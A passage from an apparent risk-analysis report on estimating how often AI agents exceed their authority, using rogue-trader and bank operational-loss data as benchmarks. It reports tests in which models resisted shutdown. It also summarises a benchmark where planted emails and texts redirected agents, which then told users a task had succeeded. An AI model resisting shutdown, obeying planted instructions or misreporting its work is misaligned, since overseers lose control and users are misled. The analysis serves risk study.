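Chernobai and colleagues' data give a rate of 0.015 cases per firm-year, a sixteenth of the survey's rate. Unauthorised transactions made up 12% of the 180 internal frauds in their sample, or about 22 cases, in roughly 1,440 firm-years. Even this rate is too high for a typical firm, because the sample includes only firms with at least one reported loss of some kind. When they widened the sample to 4,481 financial institutions, the exposure grew to about 13,000 firm-years, which would lower the rate to one case per 600 firm-years.

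Much of the gap probably comes from which cases each source covered. The survey included frauds of any size, even those that never reached a newspaper or a court. Its respondents may also have been unusually worried, and nearly half worked at firms with assets of $100 billion or more. If the survey's rate had held at the twelve largest banks for all 18 years, they would have had about 52 cases, or one per 19,000 front-office years, which is 26 times the rate for cases above $1 billion.

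A company running AI agents counts as one firm whether it has ten agents or ten thousand. It should expect 0.24, 0.015 or 0.0017 events a year, depending on which of these firm-year rates it uses. The estimate would stay the same if the company doubled its agents, so firm-years can't help it decide how many to run. But firm-years reflect shared controls, which headcount misses. One permission system and one monitoring team usually cover all the agents, so a gap in either exposes the company to every one of them.

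### What counts as one agent

Traders are much easier to count than AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that copies itself seventeen times to fix a slow internet connection and enlists models from other companies. The group then breaks into a defence contractor's network. The group might count as one agent, eighteen, or some other number, depending on whether the unit is the model, the running copy or the team. Copies may share only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), or also instructions and memories. An agent may also gradually receive new weights and instructions until nothing of the original is left.

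The shared example had 1,000 AI agents and a human rate of one event per 100,000 trader-years. Suppose that all 1,000 are copies of one model, that the company has set them up in 20 deployments with different instructions and permissions, that they run day and night, and that each begins ten sessions a day. The same company then has anything from one agent-year to several million:

| What counts as one agent-year | Agent-years | Expected AI events |
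|---|---|---|
| One model for a year | 1 | 0.00001 |
| One deployment for a year | 20 | 0.0002 |
| One running copy for a year | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 hours of work, a trader's working year | 4,380 | 0.044 |
| 5,000 decisions, a trader's yearly total | 100,000 | 1 |
| One session | 3.65 million | 36.5 |

It is hard to defend counting either the whole model as one agent or each session as a full trader-year. The first option treats a thousand jobs, each with its own access to money or data, as no more dangerous than one trader's desk. The second assigns a task of an hour or two the same risk as a year of trading. Rogue traders usually needed time to build up their losses, and Leeson's grew over two and a half years. A hidden position has little room to grow in a session that ends after an hour and carries nothing over. If the agent keeps notes or can schedule later work, its activity can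 continue across sessions, so the end of a session is no longer a natural boundary.

The rule based on decisions converts an agent's output into human work-years, so it gives the same answer as dividing by decisions and needs the same evidence. Anyone who counts an "AI worker" as a hundred people because it does the work of a hundred, and then multiplies by a rate per person, makes the same assumption without stating it.

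Counting running copies seems the best default, provided each copy has a job of roughly the same scope as a person's. The hourly rule is a reasonable variant for agents that never stop, and changes the estimate by only a factor of about four. It should count hours of work, since a copy waiting for instructions has few chances to do harm.

Arbel and colleagues would instead count whatever shares a coherent set of goals as one agent. In their example of identical twins, the law has to treat the twins as two agents if neither cares what happens to the other. But if each is content whenever either of them succeeds, the law should treat them as one, because punishing one will not deter the pair. Some AI systems may resemble the second pair. In tests by Palisade Research that the article describes, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy of them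 existed.

This approach suits liability, the article's subject, because a penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goals. It works less well for estimating a frequency, because a thousand copies with one goal still have a thousand sets of permissions to abuse, and nobody can yet identify a model's goals well enough to count them. As a remedy, the article proposes a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, which would at least give courts something definite to count.

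A company has to count incidents by the same rule it uses to count agents. If forty copies in one deployment get around the same restriction on the same afternoon, that is forty events if each running copy counts as an agent, but one event if each deployment does. Dividing one event by 1,000 copies would make the incident rate forty times too low.

### Copies that share the same weights

Forty copies of a model could realistically misbehave in one afternoon because they all run on the same weights. Unlike 1,000 traders hired by a bank, who are all different people, 1,000 copies of a model have the same dispositions, though they act in different circumstances.

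Whether copies of an AI agent go wrong independently or together does not change the expected number of events. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a trader's risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If the copies go wrong independently, the company has about a 1% chance of an event that year, and almost certainly only one. If they always go wrong together, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of 1,000 events at once. The expected number is 0.01 a year in both cases.

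Correlation does change how much a group of copies can teach. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses a formula from survey sampling, which he credits to Kish (1965), for how many independent reports a set of correlated ones is worth. With n copies and a correlation of r between any two of them, it is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 1,000 copies and r = 0.1, this is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a million copies would count as about 10. At r = 0.01 the thousand copies count as about 91, and at r = 0.5 as only two. A year without incident among 1,000 copies may therefore provide only about ten agent-years of independent evidence if r = 0.1. The conversion formula should still use 1,000, because correlation makes events cluster but doesn't change their expected number. Using 10 would cut that number a hundredfold.

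When events are rare, a correlation of 0.1 means that once one copy has gone wrong, each of the others has about a 10% chance of doing so in the same year, so about a hundred would follow. If every outbreak were that size, the company would have one about every 10,000 years instead of a single event every century. An insurer would charge the same average cost for both patterns, but would need far more money in reserve for the outbreaks.

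Measured correlations between copies are often much higher than 0.1. Bara had a small language model estimate the revenue of invented companies from memos, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the errors of repeated runs on the same memo. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment of 18,000 tasks in which pairs of agents handed work to each other. When both agents ran on the same small open model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92.

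These experiments measure honest failures on the same task, so they probably overstate the correlation for a company whose copies do different work. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found that most of the association between their errors came from shared difficulty. Some situations were hard to read, and that alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent.

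No one seems to have measured r for deliberate overreach. It presumably depends on the trigger. A software update or malicious instruction that reaches every copy could push r close to 1, while a temptation specific to one job might leave it near 0. Traders at one bank share a culture and a supervisor, so their correlation is also above 0, as the clustering of internal fraud indicates.

Mixing models makes agents' failures somewhat less correlated. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing one of two agents with a different model reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from another vendor brought no significant further reduction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A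 company with agents from five providers therefore has fewer than five independent chances of avoiding a given failure.

A single value of r can also understate the chance that all agents fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.6%. A company that estimated r from pairs of agents could get the average overlap right and still estimate the chance of all of them failing together at half its true value.

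## Dividing by the capital entrusted to the agent

Counting traders gives one with $50 million the same weight as one with $50,000, and dividing by capital corrects this. Companies already record capital as position limits, account balances and spending caps, so an analyst can add it up without first deciding whether eighteen copies of a program are one agent. Capital also appears to limit the harm, since an agent with $1 million to spend should not be able to lose $50 million.

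In the shared example, dividing by capital gave the lowest estimate, 0.0002 events a year, because each AI agent has a fiftieth of a trader's money. That estimate assumes agents with less money go wrong less often. They might go wrong just as often but lose less each time.

### Fewer events or smaller ones

These possibilities need separate exponents. As before, the expected number of events is proportional to capital to the power b. Let the average loss per event be proportional to capital to the power c. Expected loss is the product of the two, so it is proportional to capital to the power b + c.

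An analyst who uses a rate of events per dollar entrusted assumes that b is 1. An analyst who uses a rate of dollars lost per dollar entrusted assumes only that b and c add up to 1. An analyst who mixes the two rates can easily discount small accounts twice.

If each of the ten rogue traders lost the whole $50 million entrusted to him, together they lost $500 million over 50 trillion dollar-years, or $1 a year for every $100,000 entrusted. The company's AI agents hold $1 billion, so at that rate it should expect to lose $10,000 a year. The earlier estimate of $200 is much lower because it assumes that smaller accounts reduce both the number of events and the size of each one. That is right only if b and c are both 1, in which case an account fifty times smaller has an expected loss 2,500 times smaller.

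### What bank losses show about size

Evidence on b and c comes mostly from banks' operational losses, which arise from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Rogue trading accounts for a small part of these losses.

The broadest survey is the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009). The committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, collected data from 119 banks on 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. The median bank had 0.82 losses a year of at least €20,000 for every €1 billion of assets, and those losses cost it €155,555.

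If we ignore the exchange rate, a company whose agents hold $1 billion would expect about 0.8 losses a year at the banks' rate, or 4,000 times the estimate of 0.0002. The gap is mostly because the banks' rate includes other kinds of losses, such as botched transactions (31% of the total) and fraud by outsiders (26%). A bank's assets also consist largely of loans, which traders can't gamble with.

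The Basel Committee called its exposure indicators "imperfect measures of actual operational risk exposure". The typical Japanese bank had far fewer losses than banks of similar size elsewhere, while the size of losses varied less between regions. A rate per euro of assets therefore also reflects the controls, business mix and reporting habits of the banks that supplied the data.

A median rate can't show whether a bank with twice the assets has twice the losses. Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa (2000), in *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?*, tested part of this question by comparing the size of individual losses with the revenue of the firms that suffered them. Their statistics imply a sample of about 1,860 losses. Loss size rose with revenue to the power 0.15 in their first regression, and to the power 0.23 in another that gave less weight to large firms, whose losses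 varied more. A firm with twice the revenue therefore had individual losses only 11% to 17% larger.

Revenue explained about 5% of the variation in the first regression, so knowing a firm's size hardly helps to predict any particular loss. Shih and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining variation reflects the type of business, the competence of managers and the quality of controls. The low percentage does not make the exponent unreliable, since its margin of error is only about 0.03 either way.

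*Data Scaling for Operational Risk Modelling* (Na, Couto Miranda and colleagues, 2005) compared parts of banks, which are closer to the scale of individual traders than whole banks are. It used gross income to measure the size of six business units of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and eight business lines from other banks' data. Total weekly losses rose with income to the power 1.06, or nearly in proportion. The number of losses rose with income to the power 0.77, and the average loss to the power 0.29.

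With only 14 data points, the 0.29 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval for the 0.77 runs from about 0.45 to 1.10. Na and colleagues trust the sum of b and c more than either one alone because banks disagree about whether an incident is one loss of 10 million or ten losses of 1 million. Regrouping the losses changes b and c but not their sum.

Much better data come from confidential reports that the largest US banks make to the Federal Reserve. *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) analysed 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 of these banks between 2001 and 2016. After controlling for business mix, past losses and other differences, it found that a bank with 1% more assets lost about 1.2% more money and had about 1.1% more loss events.

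Subtracting the exponent for the number of losses from the exponent for the total loss gives a c of about 0.1. Curti and colleagues also report a coefficient of 0.049 for the average loss, but it should not be read as c. The exponents for the number of losses and the average loss should add up to the exponent for the total, as they do in the ABN AMRO study, and here the sum is too small. Perhaps Curti and colleagues added 1 to the average loss before taking its logarithm, as they did with the count of extreme losses.

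They found that bank size had no significant effect on internal fraud losses per dollar of assets, which does not show that capital is irrelevant to rogue trading. If fraud losses stayed the same however large the bank was, the loss per dollar would fall as banks grew, and the coefficient on size would be negative. The reported coefficient is 0.000, with a p-value of 0.80. Fraud losses that grew in strict proportion to assets, so that b + c = 1, would produce this result. So might losses that departed somewhat from proportion but varied too much for the regression to detect it.

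*Hidden Markov Regimes in Operational Loss Data* (Dionne and Saissi Hassani, 2016) provides a rough check on c. It sorts 508 losses of at least $1 million at US banks by the size of the bank. The median loss was $4.3 million in the smallest tenth, where banks had assets of about $1 billion to $8 billion, and $26.3 million in the largest tenth, where they had over $2 trillion. The median rose sixfold while assets rose several hundredfold, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.3. The true exponent may be higher, because the $1 million cut-off excludes more of the small banks' losses. The medians in between range from $6 million to $24 million, in no clear order.

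| Study | Measure of size | Number of losses (b) | Loss per event (c) | Total losses (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | Firm's revenue | – | 0.15 to 0.23 | – |
| Na and colleagues | Income of a business unit or line | 0.77 | 0.29 (not significant) | 1.06 |
| Curti and colleagues | Bank's assets | 1.06 | about 0.1 | 1.16 |
| Dionne and Saissi Hassani | Bank's assets | – | about 0.3 (median loss) | – |

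Larger banks lose more mainly because they have more losses, and only slightly because each loss is bigger. For internal fraud, the regressions by Chernobai, Jorion and Yu implied that the number of cases rises with overall firm size to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. If total fraud losses are proportional to size, the average loss per case rises with size to a power c between 0.2 and 0.5. The samples differ too much for this to be more than a plausible range.

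A single exponent can also hide a difference in how the largest losses scale with firm size. In *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, Cope and Labbi (2008) therefore applied quantile regression to loss records that banks pool through an association called ORX. This method fits a separate relation with firm size for small, medium and large losses.

Ganegoda and Evans (2012), in *A scaling model for severity of operational losses*, concentrated on the largest losses and found, contrary to earlier studies, that bank size has an important effect on how severe they are. Larger banks had heavier tails. For very large banks, the tail index (the α of the Pareto distribution) could be below 1, in which case the theoretical average loss is infinite and the sample average does not converge as more losses are recorded.

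Simulations by Curti and colleagues also suggest that losses in bad quarters grow faster with bank size than losses in ordinary ones. On their fitted curves, a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets loses about 100 times as much as a bank one-fiftieth its size in a median quarter, and about 350 times as much in a quarter with losses at the 99th percentile. Scaling down a giant bank's worst losses in proportion to assets would therefore overstate those of a smaller bank.

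A bank's losses are related to how fast it grows as well as to its size. *Haste Makes Waste* (Frame, McLemore and Mihov, 2020) used the same kind of supervisory data, extended to 2018. A bank whose assets had grown faster by one standard deviation lost an extra $57 a quarter per $1 million of assets, about 24% more. It also had more extreme losses. Losses rose whether banks expanded by themselves or bought others. Failures towards clients and faulty products were the main cause, so the finding applies only loosely to rogue trading.

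Still, Kerviel's division at Société Générale went from 4 to 23 front-office staff in two years and doubled its trading volume in twelve months, while the office that processed the trades was short of people. Companies are likely to increase the money they entrust to AI agents quickly too, so a rate per dollar from a period of slow growth may be too low.

### How regulators turn size into a charge

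Bank supervisors have to convert size into a number despite these uncertainties. Under the Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, in force since January 2023, each bank first calculates its proxy for operational risk, the Business Indicator, from three-year averages of interest, services and other items in its accounts. The bank's basic charge, meaning the reserve it must hold against operational losses, is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For an indicator of €35 billion:

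(1 × 12%) + (29 × 15%) + (5 × 18%) = €5.37 billion

A bank with an indicator of €1 billion has a basic charge of €0.12 billion. When the indicator rises 35-fold, to €35 billion, the charge rises about 45-fold, which implies an exponent of 1.07. This is close to the exponents measured for total losses.

Supervisors then multiply the basic charge by a factor that depends on the bank's own past losses. The factor is 1 when 15 times the bank's average annual losses over ten years equals the basic charge, which for the bank in the example means losses of €358 million a year. The factor rises with losses. It is normally fixed at 1 for banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, and a national supervisor may fix it at 1 for every bank in the country, so that the charge depends on size alone.

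A company could set aside a percentage of the money it entrusts to AI agents in the same way. But it should not use the 12%, because that charge covers exceptionally bad years. In the 2008 exercise, under the older rules, expected losses made up only about 11% of the typical bank's charge. The percentages also apply to a measure of income, so they can't be applied directly to an account balance.

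### From a bank to a single account

An AI agent in the shared example has an account one-fiftieth the size of a trader's. Its average loss is 0.41 times a trader's if c is 0.23, 0.56 times if c is 0.15, and 0.02 times if c is 1. The next table combines different values of b and c for the company's 1,000 agents, using a starting rate of 0.01 events a year and, again, an assumed average loss of $50 million for rogue traders.

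| b | c | Expected AI events | Average loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.01 | $20 million | $200,000 |
| 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.0005 | $16 million | $7,900 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | $50 million | $10,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0002 | $1 million | $200 |

The expected loss varies a thousandfold across the rows. Three rows roughly agree because b and c add up to about 1 in each, even though the number of events differs by a factor of fifty. An insurer who cares only about the average annual cost could accept any of the three, but a company that wants to know whether it will have an incident at all could not treat them as interchangeable.

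The bank studies support a sum near 1, but only for banks. A bank with twice the assets usually has more traders, customers and payments to process. Suppose one bank has 1,000 traders with $50 million each, a larger bank has 2,000 such traders, and every trader is equally likely to go rogue. The larger bank then has twice the capital and twice the cases, so a regression across banks gives b = 1. But doubling each trader's money would produce no extra cases, so b is 0 for an individual account.

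The same regression would also give b = 1 if cases depended on how much money each trader had. Data on whole banks cannot separate these explanations, and neither can data on business units, because a unit with more income tends to have more staff. A direct test would compare traders at one bank who did similar work under different limits.

Another problem is that the smallest banks in the study by Curti and colleagues had about $50 billion in assets, 50,000 times the AI agent's $1 million. A power law that fits banks between $50 billion and $2.5 trillion may not hold for a single account. The first row of the table gives a predicted average loss of $20 million for accounts that hold $1 million. Either the extrapolation has failed, or the agent can access more than $1 million and that figure was the wrong measure of its capital.

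### Delegated and reachable capital

An agent's delegated capital can be far smaller than its reachable capital, which is the amount it could commit or lose, including by breaking its limits. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own inspectors, shows how far Kerviel's actual positions exceeded his limits.

Kerviel officially worked with turbo warrants, a kind of option that the bank sold to clients. His managers thought this work had the lowest operational risk of the activities they supervised. He shared a market risk limit of €125 million with the other traders on his desk, and the limit applied to the desk's net position, in which purchases and sales cancel out.

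| Date | Kerviel's hidden position in index futures | Multiple of the desk's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion | 224 |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion | 240 |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion | 392 |

The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed the last of these positions. Kerviel had made hidden profits of €1.5 billion in 2007, which reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion, or 39 times the limit. Using delegated capital as an upper bound on the possible harm would have given a figure that was too low by at least that factor.

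The limit failed because it applied to recorded trades. Kerviel entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset the real ones, then cancelled them before anyone asked the other party to confirm them. The inspectors identified 947 such entries. His manager checked the desk's net position against the limit and saw nothing wrong. The bank had no control to detect large positions before netting.

On 24 October 2007, risk staff reported that the desk had exceeded its limit by €10 million because Kerviel had held shares in three companies overnight. The manager did not investigate. A week later, the hidden futures position was €30 billion, three thousand times the reported excess.

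Futures made such positions possible because a trader pays only a deposit at the start, not the full value of the contract. Kerviel's last position lost about 13% of its value, enough to cost the bank billions. An AI agent that trades futures or borrows can likewise lose more than its account holds. If an agent instead spends from a prepaid balance, with no credit and no way to top it up, its delegated and reachable capital are the same, so that capital limits the company's direct loss.

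The usual argument for capital therefore combines the advantages of two different quantities. Companies record delegated capital, but the harm can exceed it. The limit on the harm is reachable capital, which companies rarely know until someone has reached it. Reachable capital also depends as much on the employer as on the agent. An appeal court in Versailles concluded that Kerviel could not have caused such a loss without the bank's defective controls, according to the French news site Mediapart.

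Using reachable capital instead of delegated capital in the conversion can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose each human trader could have reached $5 billion, a hundred times what he was authorised to commit. If the $1 million caps on the AI agents' accounts work, each agent can reach 1/5,000 as much capital as a trader. With b at 1, the company should expect 0.000002 events a year, a hundredth of the estimate based on delegated capital. If the caps do not work and each agent could also reach $5 billion, the estimate is 0.01, the same as the estimate based on trader-years, even though the agents' official budgets have not changed.

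Reachable capital seems better used as a ceiling on severity than as a measure of how often events occur. A larger reachable sum allows a larger loss, but it is much less clear that it makes misconduct more frequent, since most traders presumably never tried to find out how much they could reach.

### Agents that hold access instead of money

Many AI agents have no budget but hold credentials, such as passwords and keys to other systems, or permission to change a company's code. Their delegated capital is zero, so for any b above 0 the formula predicts zero events. That prediction is wrong, because an agent that can delete a customer database has some chance of doing harm.

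Kerviel had access of this kind too. He could enter provisions, which are accounting adjustments to the recorded value of a trader's positions. Société Générale reserved these entries for trading assistants, but its software did not stop traders from making them. The inspectors found at least nine that hid his earnings. An entry of €1.5 billion in January 2008 concealed his 2007 earnings. Making a provision required no money and did not count against the desk's limit. An inventory of the capital entrusted to Kerviel would therefore not have included this permission, even though having it helped him keep trading.

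An analyst can put a monetary value on access by estimating what its misuse could cost. For a password to a bank account, this is the balance plus any available credit. For a database, it might be the cost of restoring the data, the business lost in the meantime and compensation to customers. Permission to change code is harder to value because the code may run in thousands of places, including on other companies' machines. Losses to outsiders can exceed the value of everything the company owns, so its assets don't set an upper limit on the estimate.

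An agent might pay invoices of up to $10,000 each but hold the login to an account with $5 million in it. If only its instructions stop it from making larger payments, its reachable capital is $5 million. If the bank rejects any payment above $10,000, the agent would need 500 payments to empty the account, and a daily cap could reduce its reach much further. The company can learn which case applies by testing the restriction, without waiting for an incident.

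The company also cannot simply add up reachable capital across agents. Suppose its 1,000 agents share a login to an account that holds $500 million. Counting the account once per agent gives $500 billion, but together the agents can lose only $500 million. At the shared example's rate of one event per 5 trillion dollar-years, $500 billion gives 0.1 events a year and $500 million gives 0.0001. The company should count the account once when estimating severity, but doing the same for frequency would imply that a thousand agents with the login are no more likely to misuse it than one.

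## Dividing by decisions, actions or opportunities

If exposure is measured by delegated capital, an agent that holds a login but no money has none. If it is measured by decisions, the same agent has exposure, because it acts whenever it deletes a record or changes a line of code. Decisions are also easier to count for AI agents than for people, since software can log what it does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists records that AI companies and cloud providers could share with insurers, including which tools an agent uses, in what order, and how often it makes a payment, runs code or writes to an outside system.

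The main argument for this denominator is that AI agents act far more often than people, and more actions ought to bring more chances to do harm. In the shared example, a rate of 2 events per billion decisions gave the company one expected event a year from 500 million decisions, and a 63% chance of at least one:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.000000002)^500,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^−1 ≈ 63%

The expected count of 1 requires only that an AI agent's average decision is as risky as a trader's. The 63% also requires the 500 million decisions to be independent. Both figures already include the agents' speed, so multiplying by speed would count it twice.

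### One choice to conceal, many false entries

A rogue trader's decisions are far from independent. According to Société Générale, Kerviel began taking unauthorised positions in 2005, kept them small through 2006 and made them large from March 2007. The bank uncovered them between 18 and 20 January 2008.

Hiding them took constant work. Besides the fictitious offsetting trades, Société Générale's inspectors found 115 pairs of invented trades at unrealistic prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, Kerviel recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The pair left him with no position but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which hid real profits of the same size. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, gives counts for all three of his techniques, totalling 1,071 false entries.

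Once Kerviel had a position to hide, he needed a new false entry whenever an old one was about to attract questions. He made 1,071 false entries, but he did not decide each time to become a rogue trader. The event to count is therefore the onset, the first in a connected series of actions by which an agent knowingly exceeds its authority.

Suppose all ten rogue traders in the example made as many false entries as Kerviel. Counting entries gives 10,710 events in 5 billion decisions, or about 2 per million. A company with two AI agents that together make a million decisions a year would expect 2.1 events a year. If it assumed the events were independent, it would estimate an 88% chance of at least one. Counting onsets instead gives 0.002 expected events and a 0.2% chance.

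Strictly, the exposure should also leave out decisions that traders made after going rogue, since they had already started. The correction is negligible because ten traders who each spent three years in concealment made 150,000 decisions, or 0.003% of the total.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which actions belong together, meant for software that charges AI agents for their actions. A refund split into five smaller refunds should not count as five unrelated exposures, so the software has to check the agent's earlier actions to recognise that the five are economically the same. Analysts can group harmful events in the same way. If an agent gets around a block and then deletes 300 records one at a time, they would count one onset.

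Decisions are harder to count when an agent has no memory between sessions. Kerviel knew each morning what he had hidden the day before. An agent without memory knows of nothing it needs to keep hidden, so if it gets around the same block in ten sessions, it has arguably made the choice ten times. But those ten choices are hardly independent, because the same model faced the same situation each time.

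Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in draft in 1980, calls this relationship dependence. It describes a person who calibrates two gauges, with a 5% chance of error on each. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one error is 9.75%. If they are completely dependent, the outcome on the first gauge always repeats on the second, and the chance stays at 5%. With a hundred gauges, the chance would be 99.4% under independence and still 5% under complete dependence. According to the handbook, analysts often assume independence for convenience where it makes little difference to the result, but the difference is large with hundreds of millions of decisions.

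Suppose each AI agent's 500,000 decisions cover only 5,000 different situations, each arising 100 times, and the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. The agent then has only as many independent chances to go wrong as a trader. As with correlated copies, the expected number of events stays at 1, but the chance of at least one event during the year falls from 63% to about 1%.

### Failure per demand and failure per hour

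Engineers have long had to choose between counting failures per occasion and counting them per hour. The basic measure in the NRC handbook is the human error probability:

human error probability = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Swain and Guttmann had previously called this the human error rate but dropped the name because some readers believe that a rate must involve time.

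The result is a probability of error per demand, where a demand is any occasion when someone has to perform the task. When errors are rare, an analyst multiplies this probability by the number of demands per hour to get an hourly figure. A technician who gets 1% of calibrations wrong and does one every 200 hours has an hourly figure of 0.00005.

The same step explains why the company estimated 0.044 events using hours worked and 1 event using decisions. A trader who works 2,000 hours a year makes 2.5 decisions an hour, while an AI agent that runs day and night makes about 57, or 23 times as many.

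*Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) recommends choosing between a rate per hour and a probability per demand according to how the part fails. A sensor usually runs continuously and can fail at any moment, so a rate per hour suits it. If a mechanical device that someone has to switch on fails, it usually does so when it is switched on, so a probability per demand suits it better.

Rogue trading resembles both. A trader goes rogue at a particular moment, perhaps when he has to report a loss and could hide it instead, and the hidden position can then grow until someone finds it. The handbook describes a similar pattern in nuclear plants, where a maintenance error disables a safety component at one moment and the component stays out of action until someone notices. It is therefore natural to use demands to measure how often cases begin and time undetected to measure how much they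 cost.

Only the structure of the handbook's method applies here. Its error probabilities mostly describe unintentional slips, such as operating the wrong control because two labels look alike, so they can't be used to estimate how often people cheat.

### Counting opportunities

A demand in the handbook's sense is narrower than a decision. Most of a trader's decisions give him no reason to cheat, and many would give him no way to, so including them in the denominator adds exposure without adding risk. An opportunity is an occasion on which the harmful act was both possible and tempting. The estimate then has three parts:

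expected AI events = agent-years × opportunities per agent-year × chance of misconduct per opportunity

Suppose a trader has ten such opportunities a year, for example a loss he could hide or a limit that keeps him from earning his bonus. The million trader-years in the example then contain 10 million opportunities, so the ten events give a rate of one per million opportunities. If an AI agent has 100 opportunities a year, the company's 1,000 agents have 100,000, and the company should expect 0.1 events a year. That is ten times the estimate based on trader-years and a tenth of the estimate based on decisions.

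In this example, one in 500 of a trader's decisions is an opportunity, compared with one in 5,000 of an AI agent's. The AI agent makes 100 times as many decisions as the trader but has only ten times as many opportunities, so the scaling exponent g is one half. A rate per decision would be right only if opportunities made up the same share of decisions for both, in which case each AI agent would have 1,000 opportunities a year.

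This denominator is weak because nobody recorded how often traders were tempted. If the true figure were two occasions a year instead of ten, the company should expect 0.5 events, and if it were 50, only 0.02. The guess about human temptation alone can therefore change the estimate 25-fold.

The definition of an opportunity is also easy to skew. An analyst who reads the known cases first, and then counts only occasions that resemble them, will find few opportunities and a high rate. The analyst therefore has to set the definition before counting. For AI agents, the definition could refer to things that software can detect, such as a refused permission, a task the agent cannot finish within its instructions, or an error it has made and not yet reported.

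Opportunities have a practical advantage over decisions as a measure of exposure, because a company can reduce them without reducing the amount of work. Barings could have removed many of Leeson's opportunities by giving someone else control of his trading records, and the number of legitimate trades would have stayed the same. Exposure measured in decisions would not have fallen after that change.

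Breaches that cause no loss also belong in the count of events. The NRC handbook calls these no-cost errors and recommends treating them as a signal to act. Its example is a cup of coffee that spills on the floor but could have spilled on the control panel. Records of rogue trading contain few such errors because they miss most traders who stopped in time, whereas agent logs may contain many. Comparing every breach in an agent's logs with only the human cases that reached the newspapers would make AI agents look worse than they are.

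### Hazards that an agent never reads

Researchers can measure the chance of misconduct per opportunity directly for AI agents, because they can create the opportunities. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, did this with BACKDROP, a benchmark built on 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. They planted up to four hazards around each task. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has chosen, and a hazard is an email in which a friend asks for a different password. The researchers ran 16 models a total of 202,290 times.

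They also recorded whether the text of each planted cue had reached the agent. An agent that never opens the email has not resisted it. The results for runs with all the hazards present, averaged over the 16 models, were:

| Hazard | Runs in which the agent read the cue | Failures, all runs | Failures, only runs in which it read the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person without authority asks for a change to the task | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
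| Text planted in a record asks for an unrelated action | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Text asks for a change in an app the task does not need | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |

For text planted in a record, the rate nearly doubles when the denominator excludes runs in which the agent never saw the text. The fourth hazard, an error message that did not show whether a change had gone through, has no such adjusted rate because the agent received the message regardless of what it chose to read.

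The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between models. Lia and Dipta found that stronger agents read more of the cues. Gemini 3.8 Flash read the requests from people without authority in 98% of runs. A rate per run would therefore make a weak agent look safer than it is if it gives up before it reaches a cue. A company that replaced it with a stronger agent could see more failures even if the chance of failure per opportunity stayed the same.

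However, some opportunities are more likely to cause failure than others. Agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when text was planted in an email, and 24.3% when it was planted in a text message. The effects of opportunities also don't simply add up. The four hazards reduced the pass rate by a total of 67.3 percentage points when planted one at a time, but by only 38.2 points when planted together, which is less than independent hazards would have. Yet 18.9% of the failures with all four present did not occur with any one hazard alone. A count of opportunities is therefore only an approximate measure of exposure, though a better one than a count of decisions.

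In the shared example, if the company's agents received 100,000 requests a year to make changes in the wrong app and complied with 23.9% of them, the benchmark's rate, they would commit 23,900 breaches a year. The estimate from rogue traders was 0.1. Most of the gap arises because the two estimates count different types of event. An agent that obeys a misleading message may not know that it is exceeding its authority, whereas the ten traders knew and hid it. Some of the agents' behaviour looks closer to concealment. In about half of the runs in which they read a request from someone without authority, they followed it and told the user that the task had succeeded, though the grader cannot show whether they knew they were exceeding their authority.

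The benchmark also doesn't measure how often agents meet such hazards at work. Lia and Dipta planted the hazards, and in most scenarios they added an instruction to read the user's texts or emails so that the agent would find them. To estimate its own risk, a company would have to combine a failure rate from tests like these with a count of opportunities from its own logs.

### Tokens, tool calls, tasks and side effects

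Most companies have no such count yet, so they use whatever their AI supplier measures. Suppliers often bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Other units are the tool call, which is a request from the model to another program, such as a search or a payment, and the task, which is a whole job that a user assigns. An action with side effects, meaning one that changes something outside the agent, is the closest of these units to a decision as defined in the shared example.

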